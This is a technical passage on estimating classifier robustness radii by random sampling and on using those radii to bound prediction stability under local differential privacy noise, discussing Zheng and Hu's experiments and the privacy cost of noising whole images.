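1. Draw n points uniformly from the ball of radius θ around x and run the classifier on each.
2. Accept θ if at most a share τ/2 of the points get a different label from x.
3. Try a larger radius after an acceptance and a smaller one after a rejection, and keep the largest accepted radius.

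Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of random samples can be from the true average, gives n = ln(2/ω) / (2(τ/2)²) points for each radius, or about 18,400 for τ = 0.02 and ω = 0.05. The final guarantee is p(1 − τ) instead of p.

A much smaller test, of 149 random points, gives the same assurance. If more than 2% of the ball has a different label, the chance that n independent random points all miss that part is less than 0.98^n, which is 0.0503 for n = 148 and 0.0493 for n = 149. So if all 149 points keep the label, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 2% of the ball has a different one.

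The general formula for the number of samples is n ≥ ln(1/ω) / ln(1/(1 − τ)), which appears in work on control systems such as *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008). Halving the tolerance τ roughly doubles this number but quadruples the number given by Hoeffding's inequality. Tempo and Dabbene (1997) had already pointed out in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* that such sample sizes are much smaller than the classical ones.

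However, the small test rejects many acceptable radii. If 0.5% of the ball has a different label, all 149 points keep the label only 47% of the time, whereas the large test would almost certainly accept. A good compromise is to draw 530 points and allow up to five label changes. This test has the same 5% error probability and accepts such a ball about 95% of the time, with one thirty-fifth of the points that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

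The 5% chance of wrongly accepting a radius applies to each test. Finding θ to two decimal places by repeated halving takes about seven tests, so the chance of wrongly accepting at least one radius could be as high as 35%. Testing radii in increasing order and stopping at the first rejection keeps this chance to at most 5%, because the search can wrongly accept a radius only if the first unacceptable one passes.

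### Whether the test points resemble the noise

The test draws points uniformly from the ball, but the noise isn't uniform. In the example with ten features, a uniformly drawn point differs from x by 0.15 per feature on average, while the Laplace noise changes each feature by 0.05 on average. This often makes the test stricter than necessary, because labels usually change more often farther from x.

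But the formula p(1 − τ) is not a valid bound in general. The points in that ball whose ten changes add up to at most 0.75 in size fill only 0.25% of its volume but receive about 92% of the Laplace noise. A classifier that changed its label on nearly all of these points would still pass the large test almost every time. The formula would then give the prediction at least a 95% chance of surviving, although the noise would change it about nine times in ten. Such a classifier is contrived, since it would have to change its label very close to x and change it back farther away. Still, the formula is a guarantee only if the actual noise, when it stays in the ball, changes the label with probability at most τ.

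Uniform sampling can also be too optimistic for ordinary networks. At a radius of 0.1, the undefended network that Zhang and colleagues tested was correct on 61.7% of points with uniform noise but only 43.2% with Laplace noise confined to the same ball. If they confined the noise by clipping it, many pixels would end up at the edge of the ball, which would explain the difference. Control theorists met this problem long ago. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu asked which distribution makes an estimated probability meaningful, and used two worst-case criteria to study the uniform distribution.

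The simplest remedy is to test with the real noise. If 149 copies of x, each noised by the actual mechanism, all keep the label, then we can be 95% confident that the noise leaves the prediction unchanged at least 98% of the time. This test doesn't rely on a ball, and the number of copies needed doesn't depend on the number of features. However, it has to be repeated for each input and each ε, which Zheng and Hu wanted to avoid. The other remedy is to prove with a verifier that the label is constant in the ball. The bound p then holds however the noise is distributed inside the ball.

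People who want to test their own input also need a copy of the classifier, because an operator who received 149 noised copies of the input could average them and remove most of the noise. Zheng and Hu suggest querying the classifier evenly over the whole input space, so that the queries reveal nothing about x. This takes about 10,000 queries with two features and a spacing of 0.01, but would take 10^49 with 49 pixels and only ten values for each.

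### Predicted and measured results

Zheng and Hu experimented on three datasets. In the first two, they added noise to only two sensitive features. They also let the range over which predictions stay constant differ between features, so the cube becomes a box, which can be much larger.

The first dataset is for predicting strokes, with age and body mass index (BMI) as the sensitive features. For one 79-year-old patient, a logistic regression classifier gave the same label whenever age was above 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the BMI, so only the noise on age can change the prediction. Under PM, the prediction has at least a 77% probability of staying the same at ε = 2 per feature, and at least 91% at ε = 4.

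Zheng and Hu compared the bounds with the share of 2,000 noised copies that kept the label. The two were very close for logistic regression. The bound was looser for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, because one box covers only part of the region where the forest's label is constant. For the record with the lowest bound, the bound was sometimes slightly above the measured share. They attribute this to sampling error, though they also left the factor 1 − τ out of these calculations.

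The experiment on the second dataset, which covers bank customers, used a weaker privacy guarantee. The mechanism has a 10% probability of sending the true values without noise. This raises a bound of ρ to 0.1 + 0.9ρ, but on average one user in ten gets no protection.

The third test used a small convolutional network on handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with noise on all 49 pixels and the same 10% exception. The bounds were far below the measured shares. Even for PM, the best mechanism, the bound rose noticeably only above ε = 4 per pixel, or 196 for the whole image. The bounds still ranked the mechanisms correctly, so they may help in choosing one even where their values are too low to be useful.

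Zheng and Hu also tried replacing the box with a region estimated from uniform random points across the whole input space. For the digits, most of the correctly labeled points were so far from the original image that the noise would almost never produce anything like them, and the estimates were unrealistically low.

Computing the bound takes under a millisecond for each ε, but this speed is a minor advantage because generating and classifying 2,000 noised copies took less than a second even for the slowest mechanism. The formula is more useful for showing how the guarantee changes with ε, at least when only a few features need protection.

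### Whole images

Suppose that a network is θ-robust at a CIFAR-10 image for θ = 8/255, and we add Laplace noise of scale b to all 3,072 values. For a 95% chance that the noised image stays in the ball, each value can have only about a 0.0513/3,072, or 1 in 60,000, chance of changing by more than θ. This requires θ/b = 11, so b is about 0.00285, or 0.7 grey levels. If we rounded the noised image back to 256 levels, about half of its values would be unchanged. The privacy parameter is about 350 per value and more than a million for the image.

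A more robust network would not help much. Even at θ = 0.5, half the range from black to white, ε would have to be 22 per value and about 68,000 for the image.

Part of the problem is the shape of the ℓ∞ ball, which requires every input value to stay in range even though a few large changes rarely matter. The linear classifier with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and a score of 0.5 has a robust radius of 0.005, so Laplace noise stays inside the ball with 95% probability only if b is at most about 0.0004. But the noise shifts the score with a standard deviation of √2·b, so the label stays the same 95% of the time even at b = 0.215. The ball therefore understates the tolerable noise by a factor of about 500.

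But noise of that size still gives an ε of 4.7 per value and about 46,500 overall. So even a perfect analysis of the classifier would not make independent Laplace noise private for whole images. *LDP-Slicing* (2026) proposes a mechanism designed for images, with a guarantee for each pixel. This is weaker than a guarantee for the whole image, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and together can reveal what is hidden in each one.
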